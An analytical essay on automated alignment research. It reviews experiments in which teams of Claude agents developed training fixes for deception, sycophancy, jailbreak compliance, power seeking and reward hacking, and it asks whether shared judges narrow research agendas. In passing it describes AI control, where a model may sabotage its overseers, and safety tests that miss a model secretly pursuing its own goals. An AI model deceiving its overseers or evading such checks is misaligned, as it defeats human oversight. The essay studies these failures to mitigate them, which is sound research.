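Variety may not explain the whole difference, because the directed agents also had advice from experts. If one of the nine directions was unusually good, giving it to all nine agents might have worked just as well. No team in this experiment shared a single human direction, so the effects of variety and advice can't be separated. The experiment also had only one team per condition. The study's confidence bands for entropy come from resampling the agents within a team, but those agents read the same forum and influenced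 one another, so the bands don't show how much a second team would have differed.

This problem seems to have been solvable in a variety of ways, since several quite different approaches beat the human baseline by a wide margin, including some that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One looks for a direction in the student's internal activations that separates true from false. Another treats the teacher as a noisy channel and estimates the probability that each label is correct. A third trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on the rest.

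According to the development notes, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments ran, and the pool was skewed towards self-training. Further sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. The common target can't have caused the skew, because the ideas came before any scores. These observations are informal, but they may help explain why undirected agents converge, and they fit the earlier evidence that models return to the same ideas when the prompt doesn't direct them elsewhere.

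### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 experiment was much larger. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Agents proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. Each team worked for up to 48 hours.

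Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the evaluator measured the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then calculated what fraction of that gap the method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80%, 40% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving only one. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (on sycophancy) to 96% (on reward hacking).

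Agents working on the same failure used very similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. Anthropic notes that these were mostly the methods favoured in the research literature. The most common technique differed between failures, so the methods were more varied overall than on any one failure. Supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, accounted for 56% of all 1,601 methods and preference optimisation for 28%.

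Some of this convergence looks like sensible learning. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it was doing better. On deception, the best agent method and the best idea from a human researcher were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. They may agree because the mechanism is a good one, or because they drew on the same literature, since both write-ups cite some of the same papers.

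Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the breadth of the agents' exploration did not correlate with performance. They sorted methods into seven to ten families for each failure and calculated normalised entropy over a moving window of 41 methods. The entropy stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly while the best score kept rising. With eight families, a value of 0.5 equals 1.5 bits, the same entropy as methods spread evenly across about 2.8 families.

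This is only weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter. The best score so far can never fall, so it will rise during any productive run whatever happens to diversity. Runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner link to exploration, but most searches make their easiest gains early. The average also hides differences between runs. Most teams settled on a single mechanism partway through, while those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring. Their best methods closed 57%, 40% and 96% of the gap, which suggests no clear relationship between continued exploration and results, and some failures are harder to fix than others. The reward-hacking run was also only 44 methods long, barely longer than the window, so it had little time to narrow.

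### Starting from human ideas

A better test is to vary the diversity of research directions and compare teams on the same problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. In 30 runs, the agents started from one human idea. In another 30 runs on the same failures and models, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

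The researchers then tried giving the agents different ideas for working on jailbreaks. Seven teams got no human ideas, seven got one idea that all five agents shared, and seven got five ideas, one per agent. The average scores stayed within one another's confidence intervals throughout, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

Teams with five ideas began with more varied methods than teams with a shared idea, but the difference was gone after about 20 methods. Measured by entropy over a moving window of eleven methods, the teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 effective families, and those with a shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of a window with ten methods from one family and one from another.

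The agents had good reasons to move away from the human ideas they started with. Their instructions were to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to switch if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. The best of the seven human ideas for jailbreaks closed only about 10% of the gap, while the best agent method in the main run closed 67%. As soon as one agent posted a better method, the other four could see its rank and copy its code.

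### Why the two results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether different starting directions help, but they differed in many other ways:

| | Weak-to-strong supervision, April | Jailbreaks, August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per team | Nine Opus 4.6 | Five Opus 4.8 |
| Varied starting points | Short, vague directions | Detailed human proposals |
| Background material | Baseline code and general guidance | Literature survey and web search |
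| Shared during the run | Findings and code | Findings, code and a ranked leaderboard |
| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 |
| What happened to the variety | It lasted | It was gone after about 20 methods |
| Best score with varied starts | 0.97, against just under 0.69 | No detectable difference |

The most convincing explanation is that variety lasted in one experiment but not in the other. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves room for dozens of ideas, so an agent can keep improving without abandoning it, whereas a detailed proposal is easier to test and reject. The August result therefore shows that brief variety didn't help on jailbreaks. By the second half of the run, there was no varied team left to compare with the others, so the run didn't test sustained variety.

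The literature survey may also have affected diversity. Before each August run, four other agents wrote structured summaries of published methods, which every agent could read. Even a team given no human ideas therefore started with several approaches to choose from, which could have partly served the same purpose as the directions assigned in April. But the survey could also have led every agent to the same well-known method.

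The problems may also need different amounts of exploration. Fixing jailbreaks has a large literature with some reliable methods, and an agent can do well by refining a standard one. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the standard methods had reached only 0.23, so there was more to gain from trying something else. Opus 4.8 may also be better than Opus 4.6 at finding a good direction by itself, although nobody ran both models on the same problem.

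Chance is harder to rule out for the April result. The gap of roughly 0.3 in PGR is large, but each condition had only one team, so the ordinary variation between teams is unknown. In the August experiments on sycophancy, repeated runs of a single condition varied by more than the differences of several percentage points that the team was trying to measure. Repeating the April experiment with several teams per condition would help, as would adding teams in which all nine agents share one of the human directions.

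### Shared forums and leaderboards

Both experiments let the agents share results, and limited evidence suggests that this improves the best score. On sycophancy, Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum and the leaderboard, so the five agents couldn't see one another's work. After 150 scored methods, the agents had closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% in the usual set-up. In another pair of runs, both without internet access, the result was 20.7% without a prepared literature review and 29.4% with one. All these differences could be noise, because each condition was run only once and repeated runs varied by more than these amounts.

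Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings during development. Copying every finding into each agent's own workspace, where the agent could browse them, worked best. Searching a remote database by keyword worked less well, because an agent found only what it already knew to look for. An agent that can browse may come across a neglected approach, so better access to the record could sometimes add variety. But agents shared findings in all three versions, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done alone.

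Neither test shows how sharing affects diversity, because both compared performance. A ranked leaderboard should push agents toward similar methods, since they can all see which method is currently ahead and get its code. It also gives them a single shared record of results, which in Hedden and Raghavan's analysis can lead everyone to abandon the better option. Isolating the agents wouldn't necessarily keep their ideas varied, though, because the pool of ideas Claude wrote in advance was skewed even without a leaderboard.

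### Accepting only novel ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried to move the agents away from familiar methods by filtering their proposals. On sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a method only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The rating was based on how likely a researcher who knew the literature would be to come up with the idea, and scores above 60 were for combinations or components that most researchers wouldn't think to try. An agent could resubmit any number of times after a rejection. The filter didn't change the score that the agents were trying to improve.

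| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Dissimilarity from earlier work | 47 | 57 | 47 | 69 |
| Share of the gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The filter accounts for most of the rise in surprise, because it excluded any method with a surprise score below 60. It is more informative that the agents found methods that passed the filter and still scored well, so their usual narrowness was at least partly a habit rather than a limit on what they could propose. The best human ideas for these two failures scored 36 and 41 for surprise, about the same as the agents' best methods without the filter.

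There was only one filtered run per failure, so the gain on sycophancy could easily be due to chance. The filter also did nothing to make the five agents propose different ideas. The judge compared each proposal with published work, so all five could pass with the same surprising idea.

### Whether one score can show what lost variety costs

A team's best score reflects only what the team found, not what it would have found in the directions it dropped. The methods that score highest may also not be the ones that matter most later.

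Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, tested the winning methods from the filtered runs with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. On power seeking, the novel method and the ordinary one had both closed 41% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the novel one was far safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the novel method had the higher benchmark score but did worse in the audit, barely better than the untrained model. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would have concluded that novelty made no difference to power seeking and helped with sycophancy.

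Above a certain level, higher benchmark scores may not mean much better behaviour. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard had an audit score of 5.4 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, and the winner had 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the middle method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. So even if a varied team and a narrow team had clearly different top scores, their models might behave similarly. These comparisons cover four methods for each of two failures, too few to establish a general pattern.

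A narrower score makes the problem worse. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on jailbreak tests they hadn't seen. A prompt-injection team that worked on one benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. On unseen benchmarks, its method made one result worse, left another almost unchanged, and closed 69% of the gap on a third. A method found with a single score can therefore sometimes transfer, but it is hard to tell beforehand when it will.

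Wen and colleagues met the same difficulty when they moved from small models to a commercial one. They applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the noisy-channel method, which had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely for it to work. They tested only one method, so the result doesn't show that the others would have failed. Methods from several families would at least have given them something else to try.

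The August experiment had more success with a production model, but it didn't test transfer because Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data directly on that model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The attempt it selected from more than 50 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 made that selection using the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. Methods found on the small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

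A score can also make a good direction look bad. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that gets a negative PGR because its training run became unstable. An automatic search that uses only the score may drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs can fix the settings and try again. If every agent reads a leaderboard and none checks the logs, one faulty run could lead the whole team to abandon the idea.

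The value of variety is clearer when methods are tested on other problems. Wen and colleagues applied two ideas that the agents had developed on the chat data to mathematics and coding. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relies on the student's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code. A team that had converged on the second idea would have scored well on the chat data but had no method that worked on code.

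## Whether the range of alignment agendas would shrink

A team that has settled on one method can usually try another, but an agenda that nobody has worked on for years is harder to revive because the people who understood it will have moved on to other work. Any forecast that a shared judge would cause agendas to be lost has to extrapolate from the evidence on methods.

### The agendas people work on now

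Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links, most of them to a single year's work, into roughly 70 agendas, which are bodies of work with similar methods or aims, or sometimes just the same leaders and collaborators. The largest is iterative alignment, which repeatedly adjusts a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. More than 500 people across the industry work on it. Reverse engineering, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a model's internal algorithms, has 100 to 200 people. Control, the search for ways to get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage that work, has 5 to 50. Most of the theoretical agendas have one to ten, including three on the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems.

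These estimates, which cover 64 agendas, give a rough measure of how varied the field is. If each range counts as its midpoint, and an open-ended estimate such as "100+" counts as its lower bound, the effective number of agendas is about 33. Iterative alignment alone has a fifth of the staff. The eight theoretical agendas with an estimate have under 2% between them, so losing all eight would lower the effective number by only about 6%. An evaluator who tracked only this number could miss the loss of nearly the whole theoretical side of the field.

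The inputs are crude. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, the same person can appear under several agendas, and the reviewers admit they mostly capture work already clear enough to publish. They also tried having a language model derive the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good. Anyone trying to track the agendas of thousands of agents automatically would face the same difficulty.

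Many of the agendas rest on different assumptions about how hard alignment will be. The case for iterative alignment depends, among other things, on models learning roughly human concepts and finding it hard to deceive people without practice. Control starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is already working against its overseers. Arb Research classifies control, debate and reverse engineering as preparation for the worst case, and sparse coding as aimed at an average case. Sparse coding breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. If agents all moved to agendas that work only when alignment is fairly easy, the loss of the other agendas would matter most if alignment turned out to be hard, which is when alignment research is most needed.

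### Which agendas a judge could score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Reasonable experts may disagree about fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for doing so. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

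Most alignment agendas involve both crisp and fuzzy tasks, in different proportions. The examples below are one reading of what several agendas set out to do:

| Agenda | What a program could score | What still takes argument |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Share of the performance gap recovered | Whether a small model is a good stand-in for a human supervisor |
| Safeguards against misuse | Share of known attacks blocked | Whether attackers will find new ones |
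| Control | Sabotage that gets through in a staged contest | Whether a future model would attack in the same way |
| Sparse coding | Performance on benchmarks for the learned features | Whether the features show how the model reasons |
| Heuristic explanations (predicting a network's behaviour from its structure) | Accuracy compared with sampling the network's outputs | Whether the predicted behaviours are the dangerous ones |
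| Agent foundations (the mathematics and philosophy of agency) | Validity of a proof | Whether the theorem describes real systems |

A developer could use any of the scores in the middle column as a reward, but they are all proxies. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely deploy an advanced model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Work on making models more capable is easier to score, since a benchmark can measure much of what those researchers want.

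Comparing agendas is harder than scoring work within one. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough, among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A reviewer can assess a proposed agenda but has no comparable way to confirm that nothing important is missing.

One possible solution is to train the judge on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations, and hope that its skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such training is no better than the evaluations. A judge of agendas would also have training data only from agendas that produce experimental results, so its assessments of agent foundations would be largely guesswork.

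Researchers can disagree about an agenda even when results are clear. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and deprioritised that research. Arb Research nevertheless list 44 outputs from sparse coding in their review of the same year and estimate that 50 to 100 people work on it. If DeepMind's team turns out to be wrong, other groups will have kept the work going, which a population of agents trained on that one team's judgement wouldn't do.

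### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a shared judge would narrow the range of agendas has four premises:

1. Research agents choose which agenda to work on.
2. One judge, or near-copies of it, scores those choices during training.
3. The judge's scores differ systematically between agendas.
4. Nobody corrects the resulting allocation.

If all four hold, training should shift agents towards the agendas that score highest, just as it shifted them towards high-scoring methods.

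Agents mostly don't choose agendas today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to eventually propose new research paradigms, and metrics to go with them, as automation progresses. Agents already make a weaker kind of choice. An agent told to reduce deception is choosing between agendas when it decides whether to probe the model's activations or change its training data. If the problem is broad enough, a choice of method is partly a choice of agenda, so the evidence on method families is relevant to agendas too.

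There is also no public evidence that any laboratory scores choices between alignment agendas with a single judge. The premise is plausible mainly because a judge is easy to share. Goel and colleagues, for example, used one grader for every goal in their rubric training. Bowkis and colleagues also assume that agents could share a reward model, and note that such agents would inherit its systematic biases.

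The claim that judges would score some alignment agendas higher than others is an extrapolation from results about families of methods. A trained verifier gave changes to attention higher average rewards than other changes to a training program, and language models share some preferences about a project's next step. Neither result involves a choice between agendas such as control and agent foundations. Still, equal average scores would be a coincidence, and scores are likely to differ partly because some agendas' results are easier to measure.

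A single rubric criterion could be enough to shrink an agenda's share of proposals. Suppose one of ten criteria requires a quantitative comparison with a baseline. Proposals in a measurable agenda meet it 90% of the time, proposals in a theoretical agenda meet it 30% of the time, and the two score equally on the other nine. Their average rewards then differ by 0.06. At the KL-penalised optimum with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, this difference multiplies the odds of choosing the measurable agenda by exp(0.06/0.05), or about 3.3. A theoretical agenda that started with 10% of the proposals would end up with about 3%. Without the penalty, it would end up with none.

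A judge could also have the opposite bias and favour grand theoretical programmes over modest experiments. A language model given only the text of a proposal can't determine whether an ambitious theory will lead anywhere, and experts found that rubric training had made research plans less feasible. The range of agendas would shrink under either bias, but different agendas would disappear.

Whether anyone would correct the allocation is the most uncertain premise, because it depends on what laboratories decide to do.

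### People as a correction and as shared judges

A laboratory can use its prompts to reserve some agents for each agenda, which is easier when it has many agents. If it had 10,000 research agents, 0.1% of them would be ten, more than three times the number of people now working on the learning-theoretic agenda. Automation could therefore give a small agenda more attention than it has ever had, even while its share of the total fell.

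Deciding how large each share should be is harder. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the high-level directions early on and later to act more like a funding body, reviewing the agents' output and allocating resources. By then, reviewers may face far more work than they can read carefully, and they may see a biased sample of it. If training has already moved most agents out of an agenda, that agenda will produce few results, and reviewers could easily conclude that it has little to offer. Reserving agents for small agendas would help only if the laboratory kept them there through a long period without visible success.

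Human research has shared judges too. According to Arb Research, a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supports more than 20 of the alignment agendas. If it disliked one of them, that would affect many research groups at once. Yet the field it helps to fund is fairly varied, and one of the funder's calls for proposals offered $40 million across 21 research areas. Unlike a judge that scores proposals one at a time, a funder can decide that its favourite area has enough money and give the next grant to another.

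Human researchers also resist being steered. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". A researcher whose grant application fails may keep the idea and apply elsewhere, whereas training changes what an agent is inclined to propose.

There is some evidence that human funders favour less distinctive work when AI helps to write it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites research on the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Proposals written with AI assistance were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. The reviewers may have preferred familiar ideas, or AI may have improved the writing while making the ideas more conventional. Either way, selection by human experts evidently doesn't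 guarantee variety.

### What AI has done to the breadth of human science

Scientists have used AI for decades, so their publications offer a rough comparison. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI. The team converted the papers to embeddings, drew repeated samples, and measured the "diameter" of the region each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

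Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

Hao and colleagues checked whether AI papers clustered in certain areas because those areas were popular, had more impact or were funding priorities, and found almost no relationship. Data availability mattered much more, because AI methods need data and scientists applied them where data were plentiful. Benchmarks might have the same effect in alignment, leading agents to concentrate on the agendas that already have them.

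The comparison is weak evidence, though. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower range doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. They could even have broadened it by covering topics that other papers missed. Most of the AI was conventional machine learning, which people used as a tool on problems they had chosen. The study excludes computer science, and therefore most alignment research. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation, and that a tighter focus may help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner.

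AI can also draw researchers towards neglected topics. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied the effects of AlphaFold2, a model that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development showed no such shift.

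These two findings can be reconciled. AI seems to narrow research when it relies on data that exist only for some topics, and to broaden research when it supplies data for topics that lacked them. The same might hold for alignment agendas. Agents that compete for the best score on existing benchmarks would probably concentrate on agendas where progress is measurable, whereas agents that built good tests for neglected agendas could make those agendas more attractive. This is only an analogy, since nobody has studied either effect in alignment.

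Ding and colleagues report a more favourable result on individual papers. In a sample of over a million publications, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure combining novelty with later citations. Papers that applied existing AI models as tools did best at recombining existing knowledge, while papers that adapted a model to a specific problem did better at introducing new concepts. Each score is for a single paper, so the result is compatible with a narrower range of topics. Many papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still address the same few questions.

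### When spreading agents is worth the cost

A narrower range isn't necessarily worse. Some of the 70 agendas are presumably dead ends, and the agents working on them could work on other agendas instead. The best allocation of agents depends on how likely each agenda is to succeed and how much an extra agent would add to it.

Suppose a laboratory has ten agents and two agendas. Agenda A is viable with probability 0.5 and agenda B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. On a viable agenda, each agent has an independent 30% chance of success, and on an unviable one nobody succeeds. The laboratory needs only one success. If all ten agents work on A, the chance of getting it is

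0.5 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.49

If five work on each agenda, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds on a viable agenda is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The overall chance is then

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.83)(1 − 0.3 × 0.83) ≈ 0.56

Yet any single agent has a better chance of success on A (15%) than on B (9%), so rewarding individual success would send all ten to A. The tenth agent on A adds only 0.6 percentage points to the laboratory's chance of success, because if A is viable, one of the other nine will almost certainly succeed. Moving that agent to B raises the laboratory's chance from 49% to 53%. The best division is six on A and four on B, which gives 57%.

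The advantage of an even split depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | All agents on A | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 49% | 56% |
| B has a 5% chance of being viable | 49% | 44% |
| A and B are never both viable | 49% | 67% |
| B is viable only if A is too | 49% | 46% |
| Each agent has a 3% chance on a viable agenda | 13% | 11% |
| The same 3% chance, but with 100 agents | 48% | 53% |

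In this example, splitting the ten agents evenly between A and B is better than putting all ten on A only if B's chance of being viable exceeds about 14%. Even when B is unlikely to be viable, putting one agent on B and nine on A gives a very slightly higher chance of success than putting all ten on A.

Whether agendas are likely to succeed or fail together matters as much as how good each one is. Two agendas that depend on the same assumption will tend to fail together, so adding the weaker one provides little protection. An agenda that depends on the opposite assumption protects well against that failure. A laboratory with most of its agents on iterative alignment would probably gain more from adding control than a second agenda that also assumes models won't deceive their overseers.

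The more agents there are, the stronger the case for spreading them across agendas. When success is rare and agents are few, each additional agent on agenda A still helps a good deal, so it makes sense to concentrate them there. With 100 agents, A already has plenty, and another would add little. If the agents are copies of one model, their attempts on the same agenda will probably resemble one another, and A will reach that point with fewer agents.

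Philosophers of science call this problem the division of cognitive labour. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can benefit when some members pursue the less promising method, and that wanting credit may lead them to do so. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended the custom of crediting only the first person to make a discovery, arguing that it helps distribute scientists among projects in a way that benefits society.

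The ten-agent example shows how competition for credit can help preserve diversity. Suppose the agents that succeed share one prize equally. If all ten work on A, each can expect 4.9% of the prize. If one agent moves to B, it can expect 6.0%, even though it is less likely to succeed there, because it has fewer rivals to share with. Ordinary reward training doesn't include this incentive.

Other work in this tradition examines how long a research community should stay divided among approaches. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) simulated scientists searching for significant approaches and reported that those who avoided what others had already explored made more progress than those who followed others. Later critics attributed some of the model's conclusions to errors in it. In Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient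 Diversity* (2010), simulated scientists who saw less of one another's evidence took longer to settle on an option but were more likely to choose the better one. This suggests that a community should pursue several approaches until it has good evidence, and then concentrate. That advice is hard to follow in alignment, because people may have to rely on an agenda before there is decisive evidence on whether it works.

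All these models also assume that someone can recognise a success. If a laboratory couldn't tell a sound alignment method from one that only looked sound, working on two agendas might leave it with two impressive results and no way to choose between them.

In that situation, variety helps in a different way, by making evidence about safety more reliable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all fail when it is wrong, all ten will miss it at least 5% of the time. Someone who treated these tests as independent would be far too confident.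 Tests from several agendas would be less likely to share the same flaw, although agents trained on one judge could still bring the same biases to all of them.

### What it would mean if agents converged

Agents left to choose for themselves might all move to one agenda. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that the agenda was the best one if they had reached it independently.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better agenda, and each judge has a 70% chance of favouring the better one. If ten agents with independent judges all choose A, the odds that A is better are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰ to 1, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If the ten agents share a judge, the odds are only 0.7/0.3 to 1, or about 2.3 to 1, the same as if a single agent had chosen A.

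Arb Research quotes Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, describing a decade in which research partners drifted apart over differences of taste, after which he and his colleagues seemed to reach a shared view. Agreement after long separate exploration is better evidence than agreement among people who never differed. But Demski's colleagues had been talking to one another throughout, so their conclusions were only partly independent.

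A laboratory could make its agents' agreement more informative by training separate groups from different starting models, with different judges and no access to one another's results. If the groups still chose the same agenda, a quirk of one judge would be an unlikely explanation. The groups could still share an error from the research literature, since all their models would have learned from it.

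Human scientists have also agreed on mistaken ideas. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves, despite having little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake with better experiments, but a mistaken consensus in alignment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovered the error.

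## Rewards and training methods that keep directions varied

Training narrows an agent's proposals mainly because it raises the average reward, so most remedies change what earns the reward or which proposals the agent learns from. Some act on the agent's choice of words, others on the families of methods it proposes or on the quantity that training maximises, and a few on the whole population of agents. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on research proposals, but only with the research problem set in advance, so no test had agents choose between alignment agendas.

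### Bonuses for varied wording

The usual remedy is an entropy bonus. A language model writes a proposal one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the bonus grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token. If H̄ is the average entropy of these choices and α sets the size of the bonus, training maximises

J + α H̄

An entropy bonus favours varied wording, which needn't mean varied ideas. If an agent can word direction A in 35 ways and direction B in only 7, its wording is most varied when it uses all 42 versions equally often, which means proposing A 83% of the time. Sinha and colleagues set up a similar choice on a grid, where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus went to the goal with 35 paths nearly every time.

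The bonus also failed to keep directions varied in the speedrun test by Zou and colleagues. The largest method family supplied 64.3% of proposals after training with the bonus and 62.1% after plain GRPO. Averaged over five random seeds, the figures were 63.1% and 60.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. But this may have been a weak test, because the bonus didn't keep the wording varied either. Token entropy fell by 15.3% with the bonus and by 8.4% without it, so a larger bonus might have done more.

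On the industrial recommender data, the bonus did help. The largest family's share was 42.8% with the bonus, compared with 50.0% after plain GRPO and 42.0% before GRPO. But the eight proposals for a test case included the correct method family 86% of the time, down from 95%.

An agent can also earn an entropy bonus without any new ideas, by varying its phrasing or adding vague filler where many different words would fit.

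### Correcting the reward for each method family

Zou and colleagues' own remedy, SPOD (Semantic Prior Optimization and Debiasing), acts on method families directly. It uses a fixed reference set of ideas to calculate each family's average reward μ_c, the mean μ̄ of those averages, and their standard deviation σ_μ. During training, proposal i from family c gets the corrected reward

R̃ᵢ = Rᵢ − β s (μ_c − μ̄) / σ_μ

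Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the GRPO group, and β is the strength of the correction, which the team set to 1. The correction lowers rewards for proposals from families that usually score well and raises them for proposals from families that usually score badly. The best proposal from each family in the group keeps its original reward, so a strong idea isn't penalized for belonging to a popular family.

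For example, attention ideas might average 0.60 in the reference set and optimizer ideas 0.50, which makes σ_μ equal to 0.05. In a group of five proposals with s = 0.057, the correction works like this:

| Proposal | Original reward | Corrected reward | Original advantage | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best | 0.66 | 0.66 | +1.41 | +1.91 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.56 | +0.71 | −0.11 |
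| Attention | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Optimizer, best | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Optimizer | 0.50 | 0.56 | −1.41 | −0.25 |

The advantages of the attention ideas add up to +2.12 before the correction and +0.85 after it, so training pushes the agent less strongly towards attention ideas.

For a family with below-average rewards, the correction is a bonus, but the exemption keeps the family's best idea from receiving it. The weaker optimizer idea therefore ends up with a higher reward than the better one. If a family has only one proposal in the group, that proposal is automatically its best and so is exempt, which means the formula doesn't help a direction the agent proposes only once.

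Leaving the exemption aside, the correction multiplies the difference between two families' average rewards by 1 − βs/σ_μ. In a group spread evenly over the families, s reflects variation within families as well as between them, so it will usually be larger than σ_μ. With β = 1, the factor is then negative, although Zou and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1 in standard settings. A negative factor makes belonging to a successful family a disadvantage, which may be why SPOD left the agent's proposals more varied than they had been before GRPO.

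In the main speedrun test, SPOD cut the largest family's share from 62.1% to 33.5%. The share of prompts for which at least one of the eight proposals belonged to a useful family, meaning one that had produced an accepted improvement, rose from 69.6% to 91.3%. The five-seed averages are slightly less favourable:

| Training | Largest family's share | Top-ranked proposal in a useful family | At least one of eight in a useful family |
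|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO (one run) | 41.5% | 39% | 78% |
| GRPO | 60.8% | 30% | 72% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 63.1% | 24% | 74% |
| SPOD | 35.5% | 40% | 87% |

Token entropy fell by 19.1% with SPOD, more than with plain GRPO or the entropy bonus, yet SPOD's proposals covered the most families of methods. Varied wording therefore seems to be a poor indicator of varied methods.

The last column of the table makes SPOD look better than it is, because there are only five families. An agent that included every family among its eight proposals would score 100%, however bad the ideas were. The top-ranked proposal is a better test, and on it SPOD did about as well as the model had done before GRPO. Even that measure only checks whether the proposal belongs to the right family. When the contestants' next improvement was to add weight decay, SPOD's top proposal suggested a different optimizer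 with larger steps and batches, and it counted as a success because both changes concerned the optimizer.

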